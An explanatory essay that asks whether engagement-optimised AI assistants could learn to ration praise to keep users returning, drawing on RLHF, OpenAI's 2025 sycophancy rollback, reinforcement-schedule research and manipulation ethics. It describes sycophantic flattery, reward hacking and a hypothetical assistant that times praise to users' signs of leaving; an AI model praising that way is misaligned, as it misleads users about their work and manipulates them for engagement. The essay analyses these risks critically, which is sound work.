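# Could engagement-optimised AI assistants learn to ration approval to keep users coming back?

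## What would it mean for an assistant to ration approval?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that answers people in ordinary language. Companies train assistants partly on human reactions, including which replies people prefer, whether they click thumbs up or thumbs down, and whether they come back the next day. This training makes the kinds of reply that earn good reactions more common. One well-known side effect is sycophancy, which means telling users what they want to hear, whether or not it is true or deserved. Sycophancy is usually constant, so a sycophantic assistant will tend to call every draft brilliant.

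Approval means any favourable social response from an assistant, including praise, warmth, agreement and encouragement. An assistant rations approval when the timing or amount varies for reasons other than the quality of what it is judging, and this variation persists because it raises engagement or satisfaction. The worry comes from psychologists' research on reinforcement schedules, the rules that determine which responses earn a reward. They study whether unpredictable rewards sustain behaviour better than reliable ones. If unpredictable praise from a machine has a similar effect, a system optimised to keep its users might end up praising them unevenly.

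### Ten essays, four assistants

Suppose a user has written ten short essays, and a panel of teachers has already graded five as strong and five as weak. The user submits all ten, one at a time, to each of four assistants. At four points the user seems about to leave, either because the messages get shorter or because one ends with "I might stop here". Two of those points come with a strong essay and two with a weak one, so the signs of leaving are unrelated to quality. Each reply either praises the essay or doesn't.

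| Assistant | Strong essays praised (of 5) | Weak essays praised (of 5) | Praised when the user seemed about to leave (of 4) | Praised at other times (of 6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Flattering | 5 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Random | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Rationing | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Every assistant except the flatterer praises five essays out of ten, so a user without the teachers' grades would struggle to tell those assistants apart. Even with the grades, the random and rationing assistants look identical, and they differ only in the last two columns. The rationing assistant roughly resembles the companion apps in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026), an interview study whose participants described AI companions that made their love conditional on the user's investment.

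Three things have to be true before the behaviour in the bottom row counts as rationed approval.

For an assistant to ration approval, its approval has to vary by more than the quality of the work explains. This condition is easy to meet, and ordinary language models already do. Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026), in *Marked Pedagogies*, had four models write feedback on 600 essays by American eighth-graders, changing only a line in the instructions about who the student was. Students whom the instructions marked by race, language or disability often got more praise and less substantive criticism for the same essays. The study does not connect this with keeping students engaged. Tan and colleagues link it to the biases of human teachers, which are reflected in the models' training text.

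The variation also has to raise engagement or satisfaction. The right comparison is with an assistant that gives the same amount of praise in a different pattern, since otherwise a rise in use might come from the praise itself rather than its pattern. The honest, random and rationing assistants each praise five essays, so if users of the rationing one come back more often, the amount of praise can't be the reason.

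The variation must also persist because of that effect. Suppose the random assistant happens to keep users coming back. If its randomness comes from a bug that nobody has noticed and nothing rewards, it isn't rationing approval. If its maker then keeps the bug because the usage figures are good, it is, even though its replies haven't changed. A table of replies therefore can't show on its own whether an assistant rations approval, because the definition depends on why the pattern persists. Rationing also doesn't require the timing in the bottom row. Praise scattered with no visible trigger would qualify too, if the scatter persisted because it kept users coming back.

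Rationing approval doesn't require a plan by the assistant or the company. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) say that an incentive for a behaviour exists when the behaviour increases the reward a system receives in training. They distinguish this from intent, which they describe as something like reasoning about how the behaviour serves an objective, and note that a system may never act on an incentive because it lacks the data or training. An incentive alone is therefore not enough for rationed approval, because the pattern must also appear and last, but no reasoning is needed. Suppose a company starts with a thousand versions of an assistant that differ by accident in when they praise, keeps the ones whose users return, makes small variations on those, and repeats the process. After enough rounds, praise may cluster around the moments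 when people would otherwise have left, even though no engineer intended it.

### How an assistant learns from human judgements

Real training is less crude than that. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, set out the usual sequence. A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. It then learns to imitate good answers that people have written. After that come comparisons: a rater sees two replies to the same request and picks the better one. Nobody can rate every reply an assistant will ever produce, so engineers use these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any reply a score. A standard formula turns scores into predicted choices:

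P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If two replies have equal scores, the reward model predicts a 50 per cent chance that a rater will prefer either one. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring reply's chance to 73 per cent, and a two-point lead raises it to 88 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit the raters' actual choices as well as possible. Then the assistant writes replies, the reward model scores them, and the training procedure makes high-scoring kinds of reply more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from an earlier version of the assistant. The penalty is needed because the reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people, and a reply can score well by exploiting its faults, which researchers call reward hacking.

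If raters slightly prefer the warmer of two replies to a weak essay, the reward model learns this preference and the assistant grows warmer. This can easily lead to flattery, but it is much harder to see how it would lead to rationing. A rater who compares two replies to a user's third essay doesn't find out whether the user stayed for the tenth, and many of these methods, as Liu and colleagues note, treat each prompt as independent of the rest. Training that scores each reply by itself is single-turn optimisation. The pattern of praise across ten essays starts to affect the score only under long-horizon optimisation, which credits a reply with what the user does later, such as returning next week.

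Companies learn from their users as well as from hired raters. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is a post-mortem on a ChatGPT update that the company withdrew within days because it flattered people. It lists what OpenAI's reward signals are meant to measure, including whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like them. The update had added a signal from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Before a launch, OpenAI also runs small A/B tests, in which it gives randomly chosen users one of two versions and compares how the groups behave. Because users are assigned at random, a difference too large to be luck must come from the versions.

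OpenAI's data from these tests include thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they mix satisfaction with engagement. A thumbs-up signals that a user liked a reply, whereas engagement metrics such as messages sent, session length and days on which a user returns measure only use. Someone who gets a perfect answer in one message may click thumbs up and leave for a week, while someone whose fourth essay got a cool reply may click thumbs down and start on a fifth. The rationing assistant withholds praise from five of the six essays that arrive while the user is settled, so it would probably do badly on thumbs, and a company that trains on thumbs alone would be better off with the flatterer. The rationing assistant's advantage, if it has one, is in return visits.

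Neither kind of figure measures whether the user is better off. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare an online platform to a party host who refills a guest's empty bowl of potato chips. The guest may love chips, or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away. In their model, a user's impulsive side takes the next item whenever the last one appealed to it; otherwise, the user's reflective side decides whether to continue. If users were purely reflective, longer sessions would mean happier users. Once impulse is involved, a session may grow because the content has become more valuable or because impulse is making more of the decisions, and its length alone doesn't show which. The platform in the model aims only at its users' wellbeing, but it can still go wrong. It would count a user as a success if they were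 about to stop after the eighth essay, got a burst of warmth and wrote two more.

### Design, training and selection

The pattern could get into an assistant by three routes, and they differ in how much learning they involve.

A designer could instruct the assistant to ration approval. Assistants follow standing instructions called a system prompt, and OpenAI edited ChatGPT's system prompt overnight to reduce the flattery in the withdrawn update while it prepared a full rollback. A companion app's system prompt could just as easily tell the assistant to be cool towards the user until the user goes quiet. If the developer kept that instruction because it worked, the app would ration approval, but nobody could say it had learned to do so.

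Training could teach an assistant to ration approval. If the reward counted users' later behaviour, replies that happened to space out their warmth would score higher, and each adjustment would spread the habit a little further without anyone having to read a transcript. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the same update, blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That is a sensible answer to flattery, but if a company judges long-term satisfaction by whether people return, it also extends the period over which a pattern of praise can be rewarded.

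Rationing could also arise when a company chooses which version of an assistant to release. Engineers build several candidates, which differ in manner in ways that no one chose, and the one with the best test figures goes out to everyone. Something close to this happened with flattery in April 2025. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that OpenAI launched a version that test users preferred and came back to more, despite doubts from the staff who judge tone. The training behind every candidate could be single-turn throughout. The long horizon enters when the company considers whether people came back before deciding what to launch, so it can end up rewarding a pattern that no reward model ever scored. Choosing among a handful of candidates per release is a weak form of search, though, which might preserve a habit that turned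 up by accident but could hardly build up an elaborate one.

### What would make varied praise manipulative?

When the honest assistant praises an essay, the user can conclude that the essay is strong. After the flatterer's praise, the chance that the essay is strong is still one in two, and many users presumably realise this. When the rationing assistant praises an essay, the chance is three in five, barely better than a guess. Yet its praise seems to mean far more than the flatterer's, because the user has seen it withhold praise from other essays. Rationed approval is therefore credible in the way honest criticism is. It influences users by making them believe an essay is good when they have almost no grounds for thinking so, and in that sense it bypasses their own judgement of the work.

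Philosophers disagree about whether bypassing someone's judgement is what makes an influence manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, substantially revised 2026) explains that "bypassing reason", taken literally, fits the popular idea of hypnosis but excludes guilt trips and nagging, whose targets keep thinking throughout. Read more loosely, the phrase also covers graphic warnings about smoking. Some writers say instead that manipulation has to be hidden. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, disagrees, arguing that an estate agent who fills a house with the smell of fresh cookies before a viewing is manipulating the buyers even if they know what the smell is for. Similarly, some users in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* could find a companion's abrupt turn to its own needs unnatural and still be drawn into comforting it.

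Klenk's own proposal fits rationed approval better. On this view an influence is manipulative when it aims at an effect and the aim of showing the person reasons doesn't explain the choice of means. The test can apply to what a feature is for, so it doesn't depend on anyone's intention. Some A/B testing tools automatically install whichever page design wins, and the winner may be a manipulative one although the site's owner only wanted more sales. The requirement that rationed approval persist because of its effect comes to nearly the same thing: the praise arrives when it does because that timing keeps people, and whether the essay deserves it doesn't come into it. (Klenk's test would also catch constant flattery that survives because users like it, so it doesn't mark rationing out as a special wrong.)

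Not everyone will agree. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, one can insist that manipulation requires intent and that an algorithm therefore doesn't manipulate, or does so only in a looser sense. One can also blame designers who took too little care. Which view is right matters little to the user, because their belief about the essay is equally unfounded in every case.

A teacher might object that all this describes good teaching. The IRIS Center's *Behavior-Specific Praise*, guidance for schools from Vanderbilt University, suggests that a pupil with challenging behaviour may need praise every few minutes at first, and that the teacher can cut back as the behaviour improves. Bohan and Smyth (2022), in *The Effect of Schedule Thinning on Student Behavior*, tried something similar in a Dublin class of 26 young children, using a game with points and stickers. Teams could earn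 a point for following the class rules every two minutes, then every three, four and finally five, and the game still worked. On a quick reading, this is rationed approval, because the rate of reward changed for reasons unconnected with the merit of any one act, and the practice was justified by keeping pupils engaged.

The likeness is limited. Before play began, the Dublin teacher explained the rules and how many chances there would be to earn a point. She still gave points for following the rules and changed only how often she checked. The rationing assistant, by contrast, praises weak essays and passes over strong ones. *The Role of EFL Teachers' Praise and Love in Preventing Students' Hopelessness*, a review about teachers of English as a foreign language, recommends praise that is consistent and tied to what the student did, because unpredictable praise leaves students unsure whether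 they performed well. A teacher who spaces out rewards also has a different aim. She hopes her pupils will be able to do without them, whereas an assistant selected for its return rate does best when users still need its approval.

A coach who withholds praise from a gifted player to keep her wanting it is a less clear case. The coach is closer to the rationing assistant than to the Dublin teacher, but may be doing it for her good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that manipulation for someone's benefit can still be wrong to some degree, and reports a suggestion by the philosopher Patricia Greenspan that the wrong lies in breaking the terms of the relationship. That seems the most useful test here. Withholding praise may fit the terms when someone has hired a coach to push them, but it seems to break them when someone has asked an assistant for a verdict on their essay.

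### What has to hold for the answer to be yes

It is easy to run together the claim that unpredictable approval affects people, the claim that an algorithm could find this out, and the claim that some assistant already does it. Evidence for one is not evidence for the next. For an assistant to learn to ration approval, all of the following would have to hold:

1. People come back more, or rate an assistant higher, when approval is unpredictable than when they get the same amount in a steady or deserved pattern.
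2. The effect carries over to approval from a machine, which costs the machine nothing and which users may discount for that reason.
3. The effect shows up in a figure that the company uses, within the period that the company measures.
4. Training, or the choice between versions, can credit a pattern that stretches over many replies.
5. Rationing beats the other ways to raise the same figure, above all constant flattery and plain usefulness.
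6. The pattern survives everything else that shapes a product, including other reward signals, staff who review its tone, and users who complain.

All six could be true of a possible assistant even if they are not all true of any assistant on the market. To show that an existing assistant rations approval, someone would have to find the pattern in its replies and then show that the pattern persists because of its effect on users.

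## Does unpredictable reward make behaviour persist?

In the classic experiments on reinforcement schedules, a hungry rat presses a lever or a hungry pigeon pecks a lit disc, and some of these responses produce food. The food is a reinforcer, an event that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity*, a paper on behavioural therapy for autism, gives the usual summary of the results: rewards that follow an unpredictable number of responses produce faster and steadier responding, and the behaviour lasts much longer after the rewards end.

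That summary conflates how fast an animal responds while rewards are coming with how long it persists after they stop. Popular versions tend to add a third claim, that the animal prefers the unpredictable schedule. But a rat can't leave its box, so it may work hard on a schedule that it would abandon for a better one, whereas the user of an assistant can close the window at any time.

### Four schedules

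The psychologist B. F. Skinner at first gave his rats a pellet for every lever press or none at all. The B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Schedules of Reinforcement* (2015), a reissue of the 1957 book by Charles Ferster and Skinner, recounts that he then rewarded only the first press after a minute had passed, and was amazed that the rats pressed more. He next rewarded them after a fixed number of presses, in sessions that sometimes ran for 24 hours, and got a quite different pattern. Varying the wait or the number adds two more schedules, making four basic ones.

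| Schedule | Example | Typical pattern in animals |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed ratio | Food after every 20th response | A pause after each reward, then a fast, steady run to the next |
| Variable ratio | Food after 20 responses on average, sometimes 3, sometimes 45 | Fast and steady, with little pausing |
| Fixed interval | Food for the first response after 60 seconds | A long pause, then faster responding as the minute runs out |
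| Variable interval | Food for the first response after a wait that averages 60 seconds | Slower than on ratio schedules, but very steady |

The speed comes mostly from the ratio, not from the unpredictability. A rat on the variable-ratio schedule that doubles its pace from 60 presses a minute to 120 also doubles its food, from 180 pellets an hour to 360. On the variable-interval schedule, the same effort would earn it less than one extra pellet an hour. Skinner gave a related reason in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record*. On an interval schedule, the chance of reward rises during any pause, so the first response after a break is especially likely to be rewarded, whereas ratio schedules tend to reward responses that come in short runs. The chance of reward per response can't be the whole explanation. *A re-examination of responding on ratio and regulated-probability interval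 schedules* points out that ratio and interval performance differ even when experimenters equalise that chance.

Unpredictability mainly removes the pauses. Just after a reward on the fixed-ratio schedule, the next one is always 20 responses away, and the animal rests. On the variable-ratio schedule, the next response might earn a reward.

An assistant that praised roughly every third essay, whatever its quality, would put its user on something like a variable-ratio schedule, and the user could get more praise by submitting more essays. The rationing assistant in the ten-essay example instead saves most of its praise for moments when the user seems about to leave. If praise reinforces behaviour the way food does, this schedule most strengthens the user's habit of saying "I might stop here".

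### When the rewards stop

Psychologists use the word extinction for the decline in a behaviour after its rewards stop for good. In a 1939 study, the American psychologist Lloyd Humphreys taught volunteers to blink at a signal by following it with a puff of air to the eye. The puff is hardly a reward, but it counts as a reinforcer because it makes the blink more frequent. Some volunteers got the puff on every trial and others on a random half of trials. Once the puffs stopped, the volunteers who had been getting them half the time kept blinking for longer, even though they had been reinforced less often.

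Behaviour rewarded only some of the time often persists longer once rewards stop than behaviour rewarded every time, which is known as the partial-reinforcement extinction effect. The effect is less dependable than *Avian Emotions*, a review of fear and frustration in birds, suggests in calling it ubiquitous across conditions and species. In a doctoral thesis, Hilton (1967) reported that it was easy to replicate when animals worked for their rewards, but that researchers had extreme difficulty producing it in animals when they simply paired a signal with an outcome. *No effect of partial reinforcement on fear extinction learning and memory* describes a more recent failure of that kind. Mice learned to fear a signal that came with the feared outcome on half of six trials, and their fear faded no more slowly than that of mice for which the signal always came with that outcome. Doubling the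 number of trials made no difference.

Partial reward can also slow learning. *Inhibited Personality Temperaments Translated Through Enhanced Avoidance and Associative Learning Increase Vulnerability* surveys eyeblink experiments with healthy people, in which partial schedules either slowed learning or left it unchanged, and then slowed extinction.

### Why a simple learning rule gets it wrong

The effect is a puzzle because the most natural account of learning predicts the reverse. Let V be the strength of an animal's expectation of reward, from 0 to 1, and let r be 1 on a trial with a reward and 0 on a trial without one. After each trial the expectation moves a fifth of the way towards what happened:

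V ← V + 0.2(r − V)

The quantity in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected. V climbs to 1 under constant reward and hovers around 0.5 when rewards come half the time. Once rewards stop, each trial multiplies V by 0.8. If animals give up when V falls below 0.1, they should persist for 11 trials after constant reward, when V reaches 0.086, but only 8 after half-time reward, when V reaches 0.084.

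Changing the learning rate doesn't help, because the expectation that starts higher never reaches the floor first. Measuring each animal against its own starting point, as experimenters often do, doesn't help either. Both expectations shrink by a fifth per trial, so the rule then predicts no difference between them.

The psychologist Abram Amsel attributed this persistence to frustration. An animal on a partial schedule is often frustrated on one trial and rewarded on the next, so it learns to treat frustration as a sign that food may be coming. An animal that has always been rewarded first experiences frustration in extinction, and it hasn't learned to keep responding despite it. John Capaldi proposed a similar explanation based on memory instead of emotion. A partially rewarded animal has often found food while remembering a recent unrewarded trial, so that memory becomes a cue to respond.

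*Frustrative nonreward* (Green, Leibenluft and colleagues, 2026), a review of a century of work on frustration, gives some good reasons to take Amsel seriously. Chlordiazepoxide, an anti-anxiety drug, eliminated the effect in animals running down an alley for food. Animals given partial reward in one apparatus also persisted longer once constant reward stopped in a different one, even when the response and the motive had changed. This would be hard to explain if partial reward had taught them only about the first apparatus.

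Neither frustration nor memory easily explains the results of an experiment that Robert Rescorla published in 1999. As Seitz, Stolyarova and Blaisdell (2024) describe in *Inhibitory Stimulus–Response Associations Influence the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, Rescorla trained each pigeon in the same session with cues that were always rewarded and cues that were only sometimes rewarded. During extinction, every bird was frustrated and could remember recent misses, whichever cue it was looking at. On either explanation, the birds should have persisted equally with both kinds of cue, but they kept responding longer to the partially rewarded kind. Other researchers have since found the same result in rats.

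Seitz and colleagues propose that an unrewarded response builds up a separate inhibition against a habit rather than erasing it. This inhibition grows quickly at first and then levels off. A pigeon that has had food on a quarter of trials already has much of its inhibition when the food stops altogether, so each further unrewarded response adds little. After constant reward, the inhibition starts from nothing and grows fast. To test this, they trained pigeons with two partially rewarded cues, and on one cue's unrewarded trials they removed the disc so the birds couldn't respond. Partial reward made responding persist longer only for the cue whose disc had stayed in place. Seitz and colleagues acknowledge that their model, taken literally, wrongly implies that enough training on a partial schedule should eventually drive responding to zero.

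### Failing to notice

A less psychological explanation goes back to work by Hobart Mowrer and Helen Jones in the 1940s. *Resistance to Extinction*, a university textbook chapter, describes their view that extinction involves learning to tell the present situation, in which no response is rewarded, from the earlier one. This is easy after constant reward, because one unrewarded response is enough to show the change, but hard after sparse reward. If each response has a 25 per cent chance of reward, ten in a row will still go unrewarded about 5.6 per cent of the time (0.75 to the tenth power).

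| Chance of reward | Probability of ten misses in a row while rewards continue | Misses needed before such a run has a probability below 0.05 | Rewards the animal would normally have had by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 50% | 0.001 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 25% | 0.056 | 11 | 2.75 |
| 10% | 0.349 | 29 | 2.9 |

The number of misses needed rises steeply as rewards get rarer, but the number of missing rewards hardly changes between the 50 and 10 per cent rows. *Affective–associative two-process theory* mentions a well-known explanation of the effect along these lines, in which persistence depends on how many expected rewards fail to arrive. An animal that persists after sparse reward may need more trials to collect the same evidence, and need not be more attached to the lever.

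Some of the rat data fit this well. *The partial reinforcement extinction effect* reports that the proportion of rewarded trials in training predicts how many trials extinction takes. *Mechanisms of the Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect*, a University of Sydney thesis, reports that the effect disappears if the partially rewarded rats get more extinction trials than the other rats, but not if they get the same number of trials and each trial is longer.

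A cue followed by food on only half its trials usually also supplies less food per minute than one always followed by food. Experimenters can separate the two factors by changing how long the cue lasts. A 10-second cue with a pellet on half its trials and a 20-second cue with a pellet on every trial both supply one pellet per 20 seconds of cue time. Harris, Kwok and Gottlieb made this sort of comparison in *The Partial Reinforcement Extinction Effect Depends on Learning About Nonreinforced Trials* and concluded that the unrewarded trials matter and the rate of reward doesn't. Sanderson, Austen and colleagues (2025), in *Probability and Rate of Reinforcement in Negative Prediction Error Learning*, also matched the rates, in mice, and found that the chance of reward per trial had no effect on extinction in either of two experiments. However, mice used to certain reward searched harder just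 after a cue ended without food. Careful versions of the basic experiment still produce different results after more than eighty years.

On most of these accounts, the effect appears only after rewards stop. An assistant that rations approval to keep its users has no reason to stop approving completely, so the closest its users come to extinction is a long run of replies without approval. Partial reward might keep them coming back during such a run, but the assistant would have caused that run.

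### Rich rewards can be harder to disrupt

Many things besides the end of rewards can interrupt a behaviour. A pigeon may have eaten already, and a person may have a busy week or find a rival app. John Nevin's theory of behavioural momentum concerns how well a behaviour resists such disruptions. In this theory, the rate of a behaviour is analogous to velocity and depends on the reward the behaviour earns, while its resistance to disruption is analogous to mass and depends on how much reward the whole situation has supplied.

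In one set of experiments, a pigeon pecks at discs of two colours. Pecks earn food equally often on both, but during one colour extra food also arrives whether or not the pigeon pecks. The pigeon pecks more slowly during that colour, because food comes anyway. But when experimenters feed the bird beforehand to make it less hungry, its pecking slows by a smaller proportion during that colour than during the other. The extra food therefore makes pecking slower but more persistent.

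Nevin and his colleague Randolph Grace reconciled this with the partial-reinforcement extinction effect by separating two opposing influences on behaviour during extinction. Rich reward gives a behaviour more mass, which helps it persist, but the end of rich reward is also a more noticeable change, which weakens it. The second influence can outweigh the first. When something else disrupts the behaviour and rewards continue as before, only the advantage of rich reward remains.

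If approval works anything like food, then under momentum theory the flattering assistant should keep its users better through a busy week or when a competitor appears, because it praises twice as often as the rationing one. Unpredictable praise has no added advantage under the theory when the total amount of praise is the same.

### What happens in people

Researchers have tested the partial-reinforcement extinction effect mainly in animals, as *Reinforcement Contingency Learning in Children with ADHD* notes, but Humphreys's eyeblink study is not the only one to find it in people. Green and colleagues describe an experiment in which people who had been rewarded only some of the time gave up more slowly than people who had been rewarded every time. They also responded more when they later returned to the setting where they had learned. Fading rewards out seems to have a similar effect to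 making them irregular. Wang, Luck and colleagues, in *The effect of gradual extinction training on the renewal*, used gradual extinction on people's fear of a signal, and people still showed fear responses after 24 extinction trials.

Outside the laboratory, partial reward has often done worse than constant reward. In a 1970s study, tree planters got less done when bonuses came irregularly than when they came every time. Field studies found this kind of drop in output even where the irregular schedule paid more on average.

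A later experiment with 24 students helps explain the discrepancy. Each student chose between two unmarked buttons 200 times for money. The first button always paid 8 points. For the first 100 choices, the second paid some students exactly 9 points every time and the rest either 17 or 1, at even odds. Both patterns paid the same average, which makes this the comparison that matters for rationed approval. For the last 100 choices, the second button paid everyone 1 point.

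While the better button still gave good rewards, students who got a steady 9 from it chose it 92 per cent of the time, and students who got irregular rewards chose it only 68 per cent of the time. After the rewards stopped, the irregular group did persist longer, choosing it on 6 per cent of clicks compared with 3 per cent for the steady group. Irregular reward therefore increased persistence, as textbooks say, but the effect was very small, and much smaller than the earlier reduction in clicks. Over the whole session, students chose the button on 36 per cent of clicks when its rewards were irregular and 48 per cent when they were steady.

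The researchers then made the alternative less attractive by reducing the 8 points its button gave. When it gave 5, irregular reward still did worse overall, with 34 per cent of clicks against 50 per cent for regular reward. When it gave only 2, irregular reward did better, with 58 per cent against 51. The researchers attribute this to people relying on a few similar past experiences. A student who thinks back to a few recent clicks may happen to recall mostly 1s, which makes a safe 8 look much better. A safe 2 has this advantage less often. The pattern also held when good and bad stretches alternated unpredictably, with a 5 per cent chance of a switch after each click. This is closer to using an assistant whose approval comes and goes than a single permanent stop is.

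This experiment is about as direct a test as the literature offers of whether the same amount of reward attracts people more when it is unpredictable, and the answer depended on what else was available. On this evidence, an unpredictable assistant would be most successful with users who have no better alternative. However, the students clicked for only ten minutes and for small sums, whereas people may use a chatbot for months. The students could also see after every click what the other button would have paid.

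People, unlike pigeons, can be told how a reward schedule works, and what they believe about it affects how they behave. In 1966 the psychologists Kaufman, Baron and Kopp put volunteers on the same variable-interval schedule but described it to them differently. Those who believed that reward depended on the number of responses worked fast, and those who believed that it came at fixed times worked slowly. The instructions had more influence than the schedule did. A user who thinks an assistant responded coolly because the essay was weak may rewrite the essay, while a user who has read that the assistant is erratic may ignore the response.

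### Do animals prefer unpredictability?

In some experiments, animals choosing between food after a fixed wait and food after a variable wait with the same average tend to choose the variable one. Either a taste for uncertainty or impatience can produce this preference. To see how impatience can, suppose that the value of food falls with delay according to a formula that psychologists often use, 1 / (1 + 0.2 × delay in seconds). Food after exactly 10 seconds is then worth 0.33. Food that arrives after either 1 second or 19 seconds, at even odds, is worth the average of 0.83 and 0.21, which is 0.52. The variable wait is worth more because food gains more value by arriving 9 seconds early than it loses by arriving 9 seconds late.

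Rationed approval, though, mainly varies whether users get praise, rather than how long they wait for it. A chatbot that answers in seconds has little room to exploit impatience by varying the delay, so pigeons' preference for variable waits is poor evidence about the effects of rationed approval.

### Dopamine and uncertain reward

Popular accounts of compulsive technology often cite dopamine, a chemical messenger that some brain cells release in response to rewards and signs of them. The relevant experiment, from 2003, used electrodes to record the activity of 188 dopamine neurons in two monkeys. The monkeys saw pictures that each signalled a particular chance, from zero to certainty, that syrup would arrive two seconds later.

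The neurons gave short bursts that matched prediction errors. A picture that signalled a likelier reward produced a bigger burst, and the syrup itself produced a bigger burst when it had been less likely. Many neurons also became slowly more active during the two-second wait, which nobody had reported before. This rise was greatest when the chance of syrup was 50 per cent and absent when the outcome was certain either way. At even odds, 29 per cent of the neurons showed a significant rise, compared with 9 per cent when syrup was guaranteed. The researchers suggested that such a signal might contribute to the appeal of gambling.

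That suggestion goes well beyond what they measured. The monkeys sat with their heads fixed, had no choices to make, gave up nothing to get the syrup and couldn't stop, so the experiment couldn't show compulsion even in monkeys. Their behaviour didn't follow the slow signal either. They licked more in anticipation the likelier the syrup was, and most when it was certain.

The slow rise may not represent uncertainty. Dopamine neurons fire only a few times a second at rest, so they can speed up a lot after good news but can't slow down much after bad news. If prediction errors gradually shift to earlier moments as an animal learns, averaging many trials would produce a rise in the middle of the wait that didn't occur in any single trial. *Reward Prediction-Error Fidelity* says that the brain findings in general are compatible with explanations such as Amsel's and Capaldi's but don't replace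 them.

Newer work by Green and colleagues bears more directly on persistence. They describe dopamine neurons in rats that become more active about a fifth of a second after an expected reward fails to arrive. When researchers used light to stimulate the corresponding pathway when a reward was missing, the rats kept pursuing the reward even after extinction. This is causal evidence that dopamine can help an animal persist through disappointment, but persistence is often sensible, and the result doesn't show that it was compulsive.

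In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons potentiates the initiation*, mice could press a lever to activate their own dopamine neurons. They pressed fast and steadily when the stimulation came promptly, but interval schedules that made them wait for it disrupted their pressing. If uncertain dopamine were what kept an animal responding, intermittent schedules should work especially well when the reward is dopamine activity itself.

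## Does approval gain force when it is scarce or unpredictable?

Approval is less obviously a reward than food or money, and approval from a machine even less so. A schedule of praise can keep users coming back only if they will do something to get the praise.

### Approval as a reward

Izuma, Saito and Sadato (2008), in *Processing of social and monetary rewards in the human striatum*, scanned the brains of 19 people, who won money in one task and learned in another that they had made a good impression. Learning this activated the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to many kinds of reward, and the active areas overlapped with those for money. The overlap may be only partial, since a study described in the review *Seven computations of the social brain* found that social and monetary rewards produced common activity while people waited for them but different activity once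 they arrived. A scan also can't show that approval is a reinforcer, because that depends on what people do afterwards. *Nucleus accumbens response to gains in reputation for the self* hints at a link with behaviour, as it reports that the response of one part of the striatum predicts people's use of social media.

The behavioural evidence is stronger. *A Meta-Analytic Review of Experiments Examining the Effects of Extrinsic Rewards* (Deci, Koestner and Ryan, 1999) combined 128 experiments on how rewards affect motivation. Experimenters usually give people an interesting task such as a puzzle, reward or praise some of them, and then measure how much they carry on when they are free to stop. Across the experiments, praise and other positive feedback raised this free-choice behaviour by 0.33 standard deviations and self-reported interest by 0.31. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 63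 per cent of unpraised people carried on less than the average praised person. Rewards for starting, finishing or doing well at the task lowered free-choice behaviour by 0.28 to 0.40 standard deviations. Praise worked less well on children than on college students.

Praise modestly increases how much people do what they were praised for. The people in these experiments went back to the puzzle, but nobody measured whether they went back to the person who had praised them. A user whose assistant praises an essay might spend the next evening writing without the assistant.

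### Praise from a machine

In *Silicon sycophants*, Fogg and Nass (1997) had 41 people do a cooperative task with a computer. One group got sincere praise, another got flattery they knew was unrelated to their performance, and the rest got neutral feedback. Compared with the neutral group, the flattered people felt better, thought they had performed better and had a higher opinion of the computer. Their responses resembled those of the people who got sincere praise. With about 14 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference between praise and flattery. Still, it counts against the idea that people will disregard a machine's approval because it takes the machine no effort.

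People may be less critical of praise from a machine than of praise from a person. When a teacher praises a pupil for finishing an easy task, the pupil may conclude that the teacher expects very little. In *Affective Feedback from Computers and its Effect on Perceived Ability and Affect* (2006), Mishra repeated a 1986 experiment on this effect with computers in place of the human evaluators. Mishra recalls in *AI's Honey Trap* (2024) that people took the computer's feedback at face value and preferred praise, even for trivial successes.

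These programs were very simple, and *Is the Media Equation a Flash in the Pan?* (Pfeifer and Bickmore, 2011) points out that such research often captures only first impressions from a single session. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (Oda, Makovi and colleagues, 2026) followed people for longer, and its results were much less encouraging for anyone hoping to keep users with praise. The researchers picked 2,442 posts and comments by fairly inexperienced users of the discussion site Reddit. They gave most of them an award, a public badge that cost the researchers a dollar, from either an apparently human account or one that announced itself as a bot. The accompanying message praised the user's logic, empathy or moral integrity, or explained that the post had won a lottery. A control group got nothing.

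None of the eight kinds of award made people significantly more active over the next 12 hours. Lottery awards from the bot seemed to make them less active, with fewer contributions (p = 0.027) and fewer words (p = 0.009) than in the control group. This drop may be due to chance. Oda and colleagues had planned to correct for the number of comparisons but reported uncorrected p-values. Multiplying the smaller one by eight, for the eight kinds of award, gives 0.072, which is above the usual significance threshold of 0.05.

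A single badge isn't a pattern of approval over time, and an award openly made by lottery differs from praise by an assistant whose arbitrary approval looks like a real judgement. This second difference seems to matter, because people cared why they received approval. They thanked the human account less often for a lottery award than for one that praised their reasoning.

### Approval that follows criticism

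In 1965 the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Darwyn Linder arranged for 80 women students to overhear another student giving her opinion of them in seven conversations. She was secretly working for the researchers. Afterwards the women rated how much they liked her on a scale from −10 to +10.

| Her opinion over the seven conversations | Average liking |
|---|---|
| Negative, then positive | 7.67 |
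| Positive throughout | 6.42 |
| Negative throughout | 2.52 |
| Positive, then negative | 0.87 |

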